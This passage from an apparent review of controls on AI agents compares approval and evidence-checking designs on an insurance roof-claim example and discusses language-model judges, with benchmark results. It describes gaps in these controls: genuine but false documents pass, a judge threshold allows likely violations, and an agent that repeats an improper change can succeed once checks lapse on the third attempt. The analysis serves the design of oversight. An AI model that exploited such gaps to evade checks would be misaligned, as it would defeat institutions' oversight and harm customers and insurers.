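In one of the 12 tasks, a customer wants to cancel the unshipped part of an order, a phone case that cost 35. The approved outcome is a refund of 35, so EffectMatch rejects a refund of 36. But if the order record were wrong and the case had already shipped, EffectMatch would still count a refund of 35 as exact, even though the approved outcome would be wrong.

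### Genuine documents that mislead

All four designs share the same difficulty. Suppose the $4,800 insurance claim is for a roof damaged in a storm, and the evidence is an estimate signed yesterday by a repairer on the insurer's approved list. The estimate may be genuine and current but false, because the repair should cost only $3,000. Or it may be accurate about the cost but fail to support the claim, because the roof gave way after years of wear that the policy doesn't cover.

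| Design | What it could check | What it would take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| State-bound approval | The estimate is present, comes from the repairer, conflicts with no recorded fact and hasn't changed | The cost and the cause of the damage |
| VeriWeave Govern | The estimate is of the required type and its source, signature and date are acceptable | The truth of the repairer's figures |
| Cognitive Admission Control | The evidence is recent, of an accepted kind and, if the policy requires it, from separate sources | The sources' honesty and the choice of requirements |
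| EffectMatch | The insurer's records changed exactly as approved | The decision to approve $4,800 |

He and Yu separate two assumptions. The first, about evidence, is that the required conditions hold whenever the controller accepts the evidence. The second, about the policy, is that the action is safe whenever those conditions hold. The inflated estimate violates the first assumption. The worn roof violates the second if the insurer asks for evidence of the cost but not of the cause.

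The insurer can improve the policy by requiring an inspector's report on the cause of the damage. It could also ask a second repairer for an independent estimate. But each new document could also be false, so the insurer has to decide how much checking a $4,800 claim justifies.

A control can easily seem to detect a falsehood when it is checking something else. In one of He and Yu's scenarios above, a properly signed report claims that the standby database is up to date when it is missing a lot of data. Cognitive Admission Control refuses the report only because it is the wrong kind of evidence. It would treat the same false claim as valid evidence if it came from an accepted measuring system. Likewise, the attacks in VeriWeave's synthetic benchmark include stale, forged and contradictory documents, all of which leave signs that the software can look for.

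Alglave and Cousot prove a general version of the limit the two shelving invoices illustrated. A control can accept all the acceptable cases and no others only if situations it can't distinguish always require the same decision. The proof takes the list of possible situations as given, so somebody still has to think of the ways an estimate could mislead.

### Language models as judges of support

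Language models can help when the evidence is available but its meaning is hard to capture in rules. Suppose the agent cites the inspector's report as proof of storm damage, but the report says that the roof's fixings had corroded over several years. A rule can confirm that the file contains a signed inspection report, but a language model could read the report and recognise that it points to wear.

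*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two methods. Code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts. A separate language model answers yes-or-no questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the action. The model gives each answer a probability, and the system counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. This threshold reduces interruptions from weak doubts, but it allows an action even when the model assigns a 90% probability to a violation.

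The researchers tested this system with several agent models on the customer-service tasks in tau-squared-bench. On telecom support tasks, the share that agents completed in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points, and all eight agents improved. On airline tasks, four of six agents improved and two got worse. These figures cover the whole system, including the code checks and the extra attempts it gave agents, so they don't measure the model's judgment alone.

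If the system flags two attempts to change a booking, the agent's next proposal runs without a check. This prevents a mistaken judge from blocking a customer indefinitely, but an agent that repeats an improper change could succeed on the third attempt. A bank or insurer would probably want a person to decide on that third attempt.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that can gather evidence or run further checks before reaching a verdict. In the roof claim, such a judge could look up the wind speed on the day of the damage or check the inspector's appointment record. A judge that only reads the file can't discover that the inspector never visited the house if the report gives no hint of it.

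Using a model's judgment means giving up some determinism. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a policy function has to return the same result for the same inputs, because otherwise nobody can verify an audit log or state what the institution guarantees. The model may also change without the institution's knowledge. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that 50 of 112 batches sent to one model judge ran on a different version from the one requested.

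An institution can recover part of this determinism by recording the model's verdict and applying a fixed rule to it. Kaptein and colleagues treat a call to a judging model as another step in the agent's recorded path. Bhadane and colleagues store a model's score for how well the facts support an assessment, and use a fixed threshold to decide what happens next. An auditor can then reproduce the decision from the stored score, whereas running the model again might produce a different one. Neither score would prove that the facts support the assessment.

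The risk also depends on what the model's score can change. In Bhadane and colleagues' design, the most restrictive applicable rule determines the outcome. A low score can send the roof claim to a person, but a high score can't release a payment that another rule would hold. A wrong score therefore either wastes a reviewer's time or leaves the insurer with only the protection of its other rules.

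Allowing the model to release cases that the rules send to review would save more work. In the VeriWeave comparison, Gemma allowed at least 29 of the 30 acceptable actions that the deterministic engines had sent to people. But a model that believed a false inspection report could then release the payment. An insurer would first need to test the model on claims whose documents look genuine and whose facts investigators have established separately.
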